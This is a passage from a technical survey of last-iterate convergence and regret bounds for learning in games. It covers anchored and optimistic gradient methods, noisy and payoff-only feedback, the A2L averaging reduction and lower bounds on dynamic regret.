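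Neither method is fast in every monotone game, because the inward pull is of order η² times the square of how strongly the players affect each other. For example, two copies of the game can be played at once, with φ = u₁v₁ + 0.01u₂v₂. The step size must stay below 1 because of the first copy. With η = 0.4, the first pair of players converges quickly, but after 10,000 rounds the second pair is still at 92% of its starting distance. If the second copy is made weaker as N grows, the gap after N rounds is of order 1/√N, which is also the worst case for these two methods.

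### Pulling back towards the start

Anchoring removes this bottleneck. The idea comes from Benjamin Halpern's 1967 work on fixed points, and it adds a pull towards the starting point that fades over time. Cai and Zheng combine it with optimism in their accelerated optimistic gradient method:

x_n = P(w_n − ηF(x_{n−1}) + (w_1 − w_n)/(n + 1)),

w_{n+1} = P(w_n − ηF(x_n) + (w_1 − w_n)/(n + 1)).

The gradient terms serve the same purpose as before. The new term acts like an added strongly convex loss, centred on w_1, whose weight decreases as 1/n. A slower decrease would add too much regret when the losses are adversarial, and a faster one would slow convergence.

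Without the pull, the weakly coupled players circle the equilibrium almost indefinitely. With it, their position after n rounds is roughly the average of the n positions they would have passed through on the circle, so their latest decision is as accurate as the running average was before. After 10,000 rounds with η = 0.4, players without the pull would have gone round more than six times, and the average of their positions would be at most 5% as far from the centre as their starting point.

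Cai and Zheng prove that with any constant step η up to 1/(√6·L), the linear gap after N rounds is at most 55D²/(ηN). The constant is large. For uv on the square, the largest permitted step gives a bound of about 1,078/N. The gap can never exceed 2, so this bound is uninformative for roughly the first 539 rounds.

Anchoring without a look-ahead also makes simultaneous gradient steps converge, but more slowly. *An Improved Last-Iterate Convergence Rate for Anchored Gradient Descent Ascent* (2026) uses steps that shrink like 1/√n and an anchor weight of order 1/n, and proves that the squared length of the gradient falls like 1/n, so the length itself falls like 1/√n. This rate cannot be improved in general, because *Monotone Inclusion Approach to Weakly Monotone Discrete-Time Finite-Horizon Mean-Field Games* (2026) constructs an example in which it is exactly 1/√n. The example is a game where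 each member of a very large population responds to the behaviour of the whole. Of the methods described here, only those that combine anchoring with a look-ahead or with optimism reach 1/n.

### Protection against an opponent who does not cooperate

All these rates assume that every player uses the same rule in a monotone game. A player who cannot rely on these conditions also wants low static regret against arbitrary losses.

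| Update rule | Gradients per update | Gap of the last iterate, all players using the rule | Static regret against arbitrary losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1 | may never shrink | √N |
| Extragradient | 2 | 1/√N | can be linear |
| Optimistic gradient | 1 | 1/√N | √N |
| Anchored extragradient | 2 | 1/N | can be linear |
| Accelerated optimistic gradient | 1 | 1/N | √N |

The two extragradient methods can have linear regret because they use the gradient at the base point only to compute the trial point. Suppose a learner on X = [−1, 1] starts at 0 and plays the base point in odd rounds and the trial point in even rounds. The loss is x in odd rounds and 0 in even rounds. The gradient in each odd round moves only the trial point, where the next gradient is 0, so the base point stays at 0. The learner's total loss over N rounds is 0, while always playing −1 would give −N/2, so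 the regret is N/2. Anchoring changes nothing, because the base point is already at the anchor. The optimistic gradient method uses every gradient to update its base point, which therefore moves to −1. Golowich and colleagues proved in 2020 that extragradient can also have linear regret inside a multi-player game, and Cai and Zheng adapted their construction to the anchored version.

The goals in the last row of the table require different step sizes. Fast convergence needs a constant step, while low regret against an adversary needs steps that shrink like 1/√n. In Cai and Zheng's method, each player chooses its step size from its own observations. The player adds up the squared changes in its gradient from round to round and keeps η = 1/(3L) as long as the total stays below 4500πD²L². If all players follow the rule in a monotone game, the total never exceeds this threshold. If the total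 does exceed it, the player switches to a step that shrinks as the total grows. The players don't need to communicate, but they do need upper bounds on L and D.

### Strategies that are probabilities

For games with finitely many actions, multiplicative weights is attractive because its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions. However, according to *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, the last iterate of its optimistic version can converge arbitrarily slowly. No bound that shrinks with N holds for all zero-sum games, even with the number of actions fixed.

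The cause is the method's long memory. Suppose action A has a total lead of 200 over action B, and B is then better by 0.01 per round. With η = 0.1, B starts with a probability of about two in a billion and needs 20,000 rounds to catch up with A. Projected gradient descent would have stopped lowering B's probability once it reached 0, so with the same step B would reach one half after 1,000 rounds. A reduction that plays averages of the method's iterates restores a 1/N rate.

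Guarantees can be much stronger for an individual game. For example, optimistic multiplicative weights converges geometrically if the equilibrium is unique, at a rate that depends on the game. Several results from 2026 have this form.

Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, study the follow-the-regularised-leader family, which includes multiplicative weights. Each round, the player picks the strategy that minimises its total past loss plus a penalty for extreme strategies. In harmonic games, which may have many players and are generally not monotone, the optimistic and extragradient versions bring the players closer to an equilibrium by a constant factor per round, under a mild regularity condition. The distance measure falls like e^(−cη²n), where c depends on the game, and the η² in the exponent matches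 the factor 1 − η² + η⁴ in the game uv. For harmonic games made up of pairwise interactions, they also prove that the version without a look-ahead moves away from equilibrium geometrically.

Regret matching, which many poker programs use, has no step size. For each action, a player keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the player's own choices, and plays actions in proportion to their positive totals. The common variant that resets negative totals to zero can fail to converge even in a game with three actions per player. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, analyse a version that adds a look-ahead and divides the vector of totals by its length, whose inverse acts as the step size. They prove that the length grows to a finite limit, so the step size settles, and that the strategies converge to a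 single equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum matrix game.

Convergence is geometric near a unique equilibrium if the final step size is small enough relative to the payoffs. Li and Huang ran 216 random games. The final step size met this condition in all 184 games where they could measure it, and the predicted rate typically matched the measured rate to three decimal places.

Some methods use a large trial step and a small actual one. Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*, do this with multiplicative weights. If the trial step is very large, each player in effect responds to the other's best response. Fasoulakis et al. prove that the method converges geometrically to an approximate equilibrium, and then to the exact one if it is unique. In their experiments, it matched or beat optimistic gradient descent.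 But they prove that its regret against arbitrary losses is not sublinear, so it is better suited to computing equilibria than to playing against arbitrary opponents.

### Noisy gradients

With noise, a constant step no longer converges to the equilibrium. Suppose the learner in the running example sees F(x) = 0.5x − 0.2 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. With η = 1, its decisions scatter around 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.23. With η = 0.1, the standard deviation falls to 0.064, but the scatter persists however long the learner runs.

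Steps of 1/(μn), here 2/n, remove it. As long as the learner stays inside X, its error after n rounds is exactly twice the average of the noise so far, or about 0.4/√n, which is 0.004 after 10,000 rounds. Jordan, Lin and Zhou (2024) report in *Adaptive, Doubly Optimal No-Regret Learning in Strongly Monotone and Exp-Concave Games* that the same schedule is optimal in strongly monotone games, where the expected squared distance to the equilibrium falls like 1/N.

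But the learner has to know μ. If it overestimates μ tenfold, it uses steps of 0.2/n, and after 10,000 rounds more than a third of its initial error remains even without noise. Jordan and colleagues designed a version of gradient descent in which each player sets its steps without knowing μ and without information from the others. Its rate is log³N/N, which is worse only by logarithmic factors. They apply it to competing retailers who decide how much to stock and cannot see, when they sell out, how much more they could have sold.

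In merely monotone games with noisy feedback, smaller steps do not bring extragradient closer to equilibrium. On the game uv, the inward pull reduces the squared distance to equilibrium by a fraction η² per round, while the noise adds η² times its variance. The two balance when the distance is about as large as the noise, whatever η is, so a smaller step only makes the learner take longer to get there. Combining a large trial step with a small actual step brings the learner closer. With a trial step of 0.5 and an actual step of 0.05, the remaining distance is about a quarter of the size of the noise.

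Anchoring provides a pull that does not shrink like η². In the simplest such method, which uses one noisy gradient g_n per round and no look-ahead, the update is

x_{n+1} = P((1 − b_n)x_n + b_n x_0 − η_n g_n), with b_n = 2/(n + 2) and η_n = 1/(L(n + 2)^(3/4)).

The exponent 3/4 balances two errors. The anchor distorts the problem in proportion to b_n/η_n, which is n^(−(1 − p)) for steps of order n^(−p). Each round, the noise adds about η_n² to the squared distance and the anchor shrinks it by a fraction of order b_n, so the noise keeps the learner at a distance of order √(η_n²/b_n), or n^(−(p − ½)). Raising p reduces the noise error but increases the anchor error, and both are n^(−1/4) when p = ¾.

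Kim and Alacaoglu proved in *Improving the Last-Iterate Guarantees of Anytime Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Variational Inequalities* (September 2026) that this method achieves the n^(−1/4) rate for constrained problems in every round, without knowing the number of rounds in advance. In 2025 the best rate for noisy monotone games was N^(−1/7). In 2026, two groups working in parallel reached N^(−1/4) when the number of rounds was known in advance, but only n^(−1/5) when it was not. The n^(−1/4) rate was already known for unconstrained problems.

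A last-iterate guarantee for a known N does not show that the learner played well before round N. As *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* points out, a learner could run any no-regret algorithm for N − 1 rounds and play the average of its decisions in round N. Its last iterate would then be excellent, even though its earlier decisions might have been poor. Bounding its dynamic regret therefore requires a guarantee for every round.

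Kim and Alacaoglu also reach n^(−1/2) with a second method that evaluates the same random sample at two successive decisions, so most of the noise cancels in the comparison. The method suits an optimiser that draws rows from a stored data set, but a player in a repeated game usually cannot use it because each round's noise occurs only once.

### Only the payoff

A player who sees only its own loss must estimate the gradient. With finitely many actions, the standard method is to sample one, divide its loss by the probability of choosing it, and set the estimate for all other actions to zero. The estimate is correct on average, but an action with probability 0.01 and loss 0.5 gives an estimate of 50 in about one round in a hundred and 0 otherwise. To limit this variance, the player must keep trying actions it believes are bad, which moves it away from equilibrium.

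Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, prove that this conflict has a cost that no algorithm can avoid if the players do not communicate or see each other's actions. In their example, the minimiser chooses a row and the maximiser a column, and the numbers are the minimiser's probabilities of losing:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| Row 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

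The minimiser needs to know whether the small number ε is positive or negative. The maximiser's equilibrium strategy is to choose each column half the time. Both rows then lose with probability ½ whatever ε is, so the minimiser learns about ε only when the maximiser deviates from equilibrium. If the deviation is δ, the information gained in a round is proportional to δ²ε².

Convergence requires δ to shrink, but the players then learn less about each other from each round. If δ shrinks like n^(−r), the total information after N rounds is about ε²N^(1 − 2r), so the minimiser cannot detect an ε smaller than N^(−(½ − r)). Its own error is then at least of that order, so r can be at most ¼ if both errors are to fall like N^(−r).

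The N^(−1/4) limit applies to the root-mean-square gap, and the limit for the expected gap is N^(−1/3). Fiegel and colleagues match both bounds, up to logarithmic factors, with a scheme in which both players either explore together or play their current best estimates. For the root-mean-square version, they explore in round n with probability about 1/√n. This gives about √N exploration rounds, enough to estimate with an error of N^(−1/4). Exploring has a gap of order 1 and happens with probability N^(−1/2), so it also contributes N^(−1/4) to the root-mean-square gap. The players must share one random number at the start so that they explore in the same rounds.

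Guarantees that hold with high probability along a single run took longer, improving from N^(−1/8) in 2023 to N^(−1/5) in 2025 and N^(−1/4) in 2026. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) obtained the N^(−1/4) rate for players who choose points from general convex sets and observe the exact payoff of the pair they played.

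Their method works in phases. In phase t, the player stays close to the average of its first t estimates and mixes in a random exploration point with weight 1/t². The player compares payoffs with and without the mixture and divides the difference by 1/t² to recover the gradient. Dividing by this small number would magnify any error, so phase t lasts about t³ rounds. After t phases, about t⁴ rounds have passed and the error is about 1/t, which gives the exponent −1/4. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) reaches the same rate in games that move between states, where the previous exponent was close to −1/9.

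If the players see each other's actions, they can estimate each entry of the payoff table separately, even when the opponent's mixture makes both rows equally good, and play the equilibrium of the estimated game. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) studies this setting, where the convergence rate improves to about 1/√N.

| Feedback | Best rate by 2025 | Best rate by late 2026 | 2026 rate after 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants |
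|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient, monotone games | 1/n | 1/n | 0.0001 |
| Noisy gradient, monotone games | N^(−1/7), N known | n^(−1/4) | 0.1 |
| Payoff only, zero-sum matrix games, high probability | n^(−1/5) | n^(−1/4) | 0.1 |
| Payoff and opponent's actions, same games | no comparable rate | about 1/√n | 0.01 |

Under these worst-case rates, halving the gap takes 16 times as many rounds for a learner that observes only payoffs, and twice as many for one with exact gradients. If a player can get better feedback, for example by recording both sides' actions in self-play, this usually helps more than a cleverer update rule.

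### Recognising a wrong choice

A learner with gradient feedback can monitor its progress with the residual ‖x − P(x − F(x))‖, which is how far a gradient step of size 1 would move x. The residual is zero if and only if x is an equilibrium. Unlike the learner's actual moves, it does not shrink just because the step size does.

| What happens | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling: the decisions keep turning through the same region, but their running average settles | gradient steps without a look-ahead in a game that is monotone but not strongly so | consecutive moves turn by a steady angle, about 6 degrees on uv with η = 0.1 | optimistic gradient or extragradient |
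| Overshoot: each move roughly reverses the one before | a step above the limit, or greedy play with β at least as large as α | halve the step and see whether the reversals stop | a smaller step, or Mann's iteration |
| Stalling: the moves become tiny but the residual does not | steps that shrink too fast, weak coupling between players, or a rule with a long memory | restart from the current point with a larger step and an empty memory | slower step decay, anchoring, or projected gradient steps |
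| Scatter: the decisions jump around without a pattern | noise with a constant step | halve the step and see whether the scatter shrinks | decreasing steps if it does, and anchoring as well if it does not |

When feedback is noisy, a residual computed from one gradient is unreliable, so the learner has to average several gradients at the same decision before computing it. If the problem changes over time, no choice of step size will make the learner converge.

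## Turning convergence rates into regret bounds, and back

A convergence rate measures how close a single decision is to equilibrium, while regret adds up the excess loss over a whole run. Most guarantees come in only one of these forms. Converting one into the other takes a few lines of algebra, but the result can be weaker than the original by a logarithmic factor or even a square root.

### Adding up a rate

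In a fixed problem, the learner's dynamic regret in round n is its gap ρ(x_n). By convexity, this is at most the linear gap, the maximum of ⟨F(x_n), x_n − x′⟩ over x′. Summing a per-round bound on either gap therefore bounds the total dynamic regret.

| Gap in round n is at most | Dynamic regret over N rounds is at most | For N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| n^(−1/4) | (4/3)N^(3/4) | 42,200 |
| 1/√n | 2√N | 2,000 |
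| 1/n | 1 + ln N | 14.8 |
| 0.9^n | 9 | 9 |

A constant C in the convergence rate multiplies the regret bound by C. In a game, the gap is the sum of what each player could gain, so the gap summed over all rounds also bounds each player's dynamic regret. Cai and Zheng used this to obtain a bound of order log N over N rounds of a monotone game, where the best earlier bound was of order √N. But their constant is large. For the game uv, they bound the gap in round n by 1,078/n, and the gap can never exceed 2. Taking the smaller of these in each round bounds the dynamic regret by about 9,200 over a million rounds.

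With noisy gradients, Kim and Alacaoglu's n^(−1/4) rate gives regret of order N^(3/4), compared with N^(4/5) for the previous method that worked without knowing N. They acknowledge that this is not the best possible regret, since standard methods keep static regret at order √N. They wanted a method whose latest decision approaches equilibrium and whose regret is still sublinear.

Adding up the per-round rates does not give a regret bound if the rate holds only in a final round that the learner fixed in advance. The doubling trick does not fully fix this. It restarts the method in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds, each tuned to its own length, so the guarantee covers only the last round of each block, or about 20 rounds out of a million. According to *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, one published 1/N rate that relied on this trick has a gap in its proof and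 holds only for some of the rounds.

Converting a regret bound back into a convergence rate loses information. If a learner's gap after n rounds is at most 1/n, then its gap after a million rounds is at most 0.000001, but its regret bound of 14.8 over those rounds implies only that the average gap is at most 0.0000148.

### Regret from the distance to equilibrium

Some convergence proofs bound the distance Δ_n = ‖x_n − x*‖ to an equilibrium x*, and not the gap. To convert such bounds, Cheng and colleagues compare the learner with x* before comparing it with the best response. Write f_n for f_{x_n} and p_n for the minimiser of f_n. The regret in round n is then E_n + M_n, where

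E_n = f_n(x_n) − f_n(x*) and M_n = f_n(x*) − f_n(p_n).

E_n is the learner's excess loss over the fixed decision x*, and its sum over all rounds is the static regret against x*. Each E_n is at most GΔ_n, where G is the largest gradient norm.

M_n is the cost of playing x* in a situation that x* did not create. In its own situation, x* is optimal, so no direction inside X lowers f_{x*} there. The gradient of f_n at x* differs from that of f_{x*} by at most βΔ_n. Moving a distance r away from x* can therefore lower f_n by at most

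βΔ_n·r − (α/2)r²,

where the last term comes from strong convexity. Since r is at most D, this is at most βDΔ_n. It is also at most β²Δ_n²/(2α), its largest value over all r. Adding everything up gives

dynamic regret ≤ min(G·ΣΔ_n, static regret against x*) + Σ min(βDΔ_n, β²Δ_n²/(2α)).

The bound is exact in the running example, where the target is 0.2 + 0.5x. The target is always halfway between the decision x and the equilibrium 0.4, so E_n is 0 and M_n is 0.125Δ_n², which equals β²Δ_n²/(2α). Greedy play from 0 gives distances Δ_n of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and so on, whose squares add up to 0.213. The bound is therefore 0.0267, which is the total regret computed earlier. Using GΣΔ_n in place of the static regret would give a bound of 0.59.

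If the distance Δ_n shrinks like 1/√n, the distances sum to order √N, but their squares sum to only order log N. The static regret against x* then determines whether the total is closer to log N or to √N.

The same decomposition gives a lower bound on dynamic regret in some problems. Suppose that, for every x, x* is at least as good as x in the situation that x creates. Then E_n is never negative, and strong convexity makes M_n at least (α/2)‖p_n − x*‖². If a learner has low dynamic regret, its best responses must therefore approach x*. The running example meets this condition, but the earlier example with target 0.2 + 0.7x does not.

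### Reducing dynamic regret to static regret

If α exceeds β, the learner does not need a convergence proof at all. F is then strongly monotone with constant α − β, and since x* is an equilibrium,

⟨F(x_n), x_n − x*⟩ ≥ (α − β)Δ_n².

Let S be the sum of the left-hand sides over all rounds. This is the learner's static regret against x* when the tangent at x_n replaces each loss, and it is what the standard proofs for online gradient descent bound. The squared distances thus add up to at most S/(α − β). By convexity, S is also at least as large as the static regret against x*. Inserting both facts into the bound above gives

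dynamic regret ≤ (1 + β²/(2α(α − β)))·S.

With α = 1, the factor is 1.25 for β = 0.5, about 5 for β = 0.9 and 50 for β = 0.99. Online gradient descent keeps S below 1.5·DG√N, so its dynamic regret is also of order √N. Cheng and colleagues do not claim that this corollary is tight. For example, greedy play has constant dynamic regret whenever α exceeds β.

The corollary is most useful when the gradients are imperfect. Suppose the learner observes

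g_n = F(x_n) + ε_n + ξ_n,

where ε_n is random noise with mean zero and ξ_n is a bias that an adversary may choose. Let Ξ be the sum of the lengths of all the biases. Cheng and colleagues prove that mirror descent with steps of 1/√n then has expected dynamic regret of order √N + Ξ. To see where the two terms come from, replace F(x_n) in S by g_n − ε_n − ξ_n. The g_n part is of order √N by the usual proof. The noise part has mean zero, because the learner chooses x_n before the noise occurs. The bias part is at most DΞ. The theorem requires the opponent to fix f before learning starts. If it could choose f later, x* might depend on the noise, and the noise part might no longer average out.

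A bias that shrinks like 1/√n adds only another term of order √N to the regret, but a constant bias makes the regret linear in N. In the running example, a bias of 0.1 moves the learner's resting point from 0.4 to 0.2, where the gap is 0.005, so its regret over 10,000 rounds is 50.

Regret from noise alone can be much less than √N if the learner knows μ. With steps of 2/n and a noise standard deviation of 0.2, the earlier learner had an error of about 0.4/√n. Its expected gap is therefore 0.02/n, which adds up to a regret of about 0.2 over 10,000 rounds.

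### Fixed-point iterations as regret minimisers

As β approaches α, the factor in the corollary grows without limit. At α = β the corollary no longer applies. This case includes every fixed-point problem whose map T never increases distances, with f_x(x′) = ½‖x′ − T(x)‖². For these problems, Kwon (2025), in *A Regret Minimization Approach to Fixed-Point Iterations*, found a direct link to regret. If x* is a fixed point, then ‖T(x) − x*‖² ≤ ‖x − x*‖². Writing T(x) − x* as the sum of T(x) − x and x − x*, and expanding the square, gives

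‖T(x) − x‖² ≤ 2⟨x − T(x), x − x*⟩.

The left-hand side is twice the gap ρ(x), and x − T(x) is F(x), so ρ(x) ≤ ⟨F(x), x − x*⟩. Summing over the rounds shows that the dynamic regret R is at most S.

Online gradient descent with a constant step λ is Mann's iteration. From the earlier proof for gradient descent, S is at most ‖x_1 − x*‖²/(2λ) plus λ/2 times the sum of ‖F(x_n)‖². Because ‖F(x_n)‖² is twice the gap, that last term is exactly λR. So

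R ≤ ‖x_1 − x*‖²/(2λ) + λR,

and for λ = ½ this gives R ≤ 2‖x_1 − x*‖². The dynamic regret stays bounded however long the learner plays, even though α equals β. When T rotates the plane by 90 degrees, the gap is the squared distance to the centre, which halves in every round. The total is then exactly 2‖x_1 − x*‖², so the constant cannot be improved.

Kwon states the result for the residual ‖T(x) − x‖ and recovers the earlier 1/√N bound for the latest decision.

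The new derivation lets other regret minimisers replace gradient descent. Kwon uses AdaGrad, a family of methods that set their steps from the gradients seen so far. The map T(x) = (−5x₁, 0.99x₂), for example, has its fixed point at the origin. Mann's iteration with λ = ½ multiplies x₁ by −2 in each round and diverges. Dividing the move T(x) − x by 6 brings x₁ to 0 in one round, but x₂ takes more than 400 rounds to halve. Dividing the first coordinate of the move by 6 and the second by 0.01 brings both to 0 in one round.

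In general, nobody knows these divisors in advance. Kwon proves that the simplest version of AdaGrad does about as well as the best single divisor, and that a version with a separate divisor for each coordinate does about as well as the best such divisors. These guarantees cover only the best decision so far. Without a good estimate of the distance to the fixed point, the bound for the simplest version grows with the square of that distance. The bound for separate divisors depends on how far the iterates get from the fixed point.

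### From static regret to the average decision

Static regret also gives a guarantee for the average decision, x̂ = (x_1 + … + x_N)/N. It does not need strong convexity, only a monotone Φ with Φ(x, x) = 0 that is convex in its second argument. Let the losses be f_x(x′) = Φ(x, x′). For every x in X,

Φ(x, x̂) ≤ (1/N) Σ Φ(x, x_n) ≤ −(1/N) Σ Φ(x_n, x) = (1/N) Σ [f_n(x_n) − f_n(x)].

The first inequality follows from convexity and the second from monotonicity. The right-hand side is at most the static regret divided by N. Cheng and colleagues thus bound the dual residual of x̂, which is the largest value of Φ(x, x̂) over x, by the average static regret.

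A learner that plays x̂ cares about the gap ρ(x̂), also called the primal residual, which is the most it can gain in the situation that x̂ creates. The dual residual instead compares x̂ with each alternative x in the situation that x creates. The two can differ a lot. For the problem of minimising x²/2 on [−1, 1] with the linear bifunction Φ(x, x′) = x(x′ − x), the dual residual at x̂ = 0.1 is 0.0025, but the gap is 0.11.

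To bound the gap by the dual residual ε, take any alternative y and let z be the point a small fraction t of the way from x̂ to y. When the query argument is z, x̂ is at most ε worse than z. Because z lies between x̂ and y, convexity then implies that y is at most about ε/t better than z. Changing the query argument from z back to x̂ changes Φ by at most KtD, where K is how fast Φ changes with that argument. The gap is therefore at most about ε/t + KtD, and choosing t to balance the two terms gives a bound proportional to √ε.

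If Φ is strongly convex in the decision argument, alternatives far from x̂ are less attractive, and the error from changing the situation scales as t² instead of t. This makes the bound proportional to ε^(2/3).

If Φ is skew-symmetric, Φ(x, x̂) equals −Φ(x̂, x), so the dual residual and the gap are equal and the conversion loses nothing. Skew-symmetry holds for saddle-point problems, including two-player zero-sum games, and for minimisation with the original, non-linear bifunction. With that bifunction, both residuals for the function x²/2 at x̂ = 0.1 are 0.005, so the loss in the example above came entirely from using the linear one.

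| Problem | Gap of the average if static regret is √N | Rounds to reach 0.01, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Φ monotone | N^(−1/4) | 100,000,000 |
| Φ monotone and strongly convex in x′ | N^(−1/3) | 1,000,000 |
| Φ skew-symmetric | N^(−1/2) | 10,000 |

In zero-sum matrix games, the gap of the average strategies equals the sum of the players' static regrets divided by N. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* proves the same identity for zero-sum polymatrix games. In these games, players form a network, each player uses a single strategy in two-player games against all of its neighbours, and the payoffs of all players sum to zero.

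Because the identity concerns only the strategies the players used, it also applies to algorithms that can do badly against other opponents. In fictitious play, each player chooses the best reply to the opponent's past play. An adversary can make the regret of this rule linear, but Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the players' total regret is sublinear when both use it in a zero-sum game. In *Optimism Without Regularization*, Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025) prove that a version that counts the latest round twice has constant total regret in games with two actions per player and a unique equilibrium that uses both actions, so the averages converge like 1/N. In their experiments, the regret also stayed constant over 10,000 rounds in games with 15 actions per player.

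*Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (2026) also achieves constant static regret in games with more players and general payoffs, but the averages in these games need not be close to a Nash equilibrium.

### Playing the average

A player could simply play the average of its past decisions, but its opponents would then face different strategies and the whole run would change. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* solves this with a reduction called A2L. Each player runs an ordinary learning algorithm in private, as a base. In round n, the player follows these steps:

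1. Get a proposal b_n from the base algorithm.
2. Play the average of all proposals so far, x_n = (b_1 + … + b_n)/n.
3. Observe the gradient ḡ_n, which depends on the averages that the opponents played.
4. Compute g_n = n·ḡ_n − (g_1 + … + g_{n−1}).
5. Give g_n to the base algorithm as its feedback.

Step 4 recovers the gradient that the player would have seen if everyone had played their proposals. In the game uv, the minimiser's gradient is v. Suppose the maximiser proposes 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1. It plays the running averages 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and the minimiser observes only these. The minimiser computes g_1 = 0.4, g_2 = 2·0.1 − 0.4 = −0.2 and g_3 = 3·0.1 − 0.2 = 0.1, which are the gradients at the three proposals.

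The proof is by induction. If every base algorithm has received the right gradients so far, its next proposal is the same as in a run without the reduction. The gradient at the new averages is the average of the gradients at the proposals, so step 4 again gives the right gradients. Each player's decision in round n is therefore the average of the first n decisions of the original run, and every guarantee for that average also holds for the latest decision.

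With optimistic multiplicative weights (also called optimistic Hedge) as the base, the total static regret in a zero-sum game is at most a constant times log d, where d is the number of actions per player. The gap in round n is then of order (log d)/n, and each player's dynamic regret over N rounds is of order log d·log N. *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge* gives the constants for payoffs between −1 and 1. If the players have m and k actions, each player's dynamic regret is at most (2 ln(mk) + 1)(ln N + 1). With 1,000 actions each, this bound is about 292 over 10,000 rounds.

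Accelerated optimistic gradient also has a 1/n rate, but its constant grows with L, which can be as large as 1,000 in such a game. At L = 1,000, Cai and Zheng's bound is about 539,000/n, which exceeds 2, the largest possible gap, for the first 269,000 rounds. The A2L bound falls below 2 after about 15 rounds.

### Where the reduction needs linearity

Step 4 works only if the gradient at an average of strategies is the average of the gradients. The paper therefore requires each player's payoff to be linear in its own strategy and linear in the joint strategy of all the others. Two-player matrix games and polymatrix games meet this condition.

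The reduction fails for most three-player games. Suppose the loss of player 1 is x₁x₂x₃, so that its gradient is x₂x₃. If the other two players propose (1, 1) and then (−1, −1), the gradient at both proposals is 1. But in round 2 they play their averages, (0, 0), and player 1 observes a gradient of 0. It then computes the gradient at the second proposal as 2·0 − 1 = −1, when the correct value is 1. The reduction also fails for curved losses in general. If the loss is u⁴/4 + uv, the gradient contains u³, and the cube of an average is generally not the average of the cubes. Extragradient and the optimistic gradient method, by contrast, work for general convex-concave problems.

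The reduction also requires all players to use it. If an opponent doesn't, the recovered gradients may not match any strategy that it played. The paper suggests a safeguard in which each player tracks its own regret and switches to a standard algorithm if the regret exceeds a constant times log N. No player switches when everyone follows the reduction. After switching, a player's static regret is at worst of order √N.

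Errors in the observed gradient are more serious, because step 4 multiplies them by n. With payoff-only feedback, the players therefore repeat the same average many times before they update. Phase t lasts about d·t⁴ rounds, and the players spend a share 1/t of it on random actions, so each action gets at least about t³ samples. The estimate then has an error of about t^(−3/2), which becomes about t^(−1/2) when multiplied by t. The sum of the squares of these errors grows only logarithmically, so they hardly affect the base algorithm's regret. After t phases, about d·t⁵ rounds have passed and the gap is about 1/t. This explains the N^(−1/5) rate, which corresponds to dynamic regret of order N^(4/5).

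### How low dynamic regret can be

Dynamic regret of order log d·log N is unavoidable for the averaged version of optimistic multiplicative weights. *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge* constructs a zero-sum game in which each player's dynamic regret is at least about ln d·ln N/(2η), where η is the step size. In this game, each player has one action that is better than all the others whatever the opponent does.

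With 1,000 actions, η = ½ and a payoff difference of 1, the base algorithm starts with equal probabilities and needs about 14 rounds to move most of its probability to the best action. If the player followed the base algorithm directly, its total dynamic regret would level off at about 13. Under the reduction, the early mistakes remain in the average and add about 13/n to the regret in round n. Over 10,000 rounds this adds up to about 100, and it keeps growing with log N. Averaging helps in games where the base algorithm cycles, but it increases regret in easy games like this one.

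The paper also shows that the regret bounds can depend less on the number of actions if each player knows how many the other has. If one player has a million actions and the other has 10, better step sizes lower the bound on total static regret from 33 to 24, and the bound on dynamic regret falls in the same proportion.

These results leave open whether a different algorithm could do better. *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (Tsuchiya, 2026) gives a lower bound for every deterministic algorithm, even if the players see each other's strategies and feedback. The proof builds the payoff matrix while the algorithms run. In each round, it adds a term to the matrix that leaves all payoffs observed so far unchanged, so the algorithms would have behaved the same way on the finished matrix. The term also raises the players' total regret by at least 1/3. The construction needs actions whose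 flaws or merits the players have not yet discovered, and each round uses up about half of them, so it can run for about log₂ d rounds.

The resulting lower bound on static regret is of order log d when both players have d actions, so the average strategies cannot in general converge faster than log d/N, a rate that optimistic multiplicative weights achieves. Dynamic regret is at least as large as static regret, so it is also at least of order log d, but this bound does not grow with N.

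In 2023, Cai and Zheng asked what the lowest possible dynamic regret is in smooth monotone games. Neither of these lower bounds answers the question, because one applies only to the averaged algorithm and the other is a factor of log N below the best upper bound.

The result that no gradient method can beat the 1/n rate doesn't show that log N is necessary either, because the hard game may be different for each n, while regret adds up the gaps in a single game. For instance, optimistic multiplicative weights converges geometrically in a zero-sum matrix game with a unique equilibrium, so its total dynamic regret in that game is finite. One way to prove that log N is necessary would be to find, for every algorithm and every N, a single game in which the gap stays of order 1/n throughout the first N rounds.

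## Following an equilibrium that moves

The rates in the last section assume a fixed equilibrium. In practice, outside causes such as growing demand, changing seasons, and competitors entering or leaving often move it. In round n, the learner faces an operator F_n with its own equilibrium x*_n, and must choose x_n before seeing F_n. It can no longer converge to a single point, but it can try to keep x_n close to x*_n.

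Let v_n be the distance from x*_n to x*_{n+1}. The path length is the sum of the v_n, and the squared path length V is the sum of their squares. Let Δ_n be the distance from the learner's decision x_n to x*_n. The tracking error τ is the sum of Δ_n² over all rounds.

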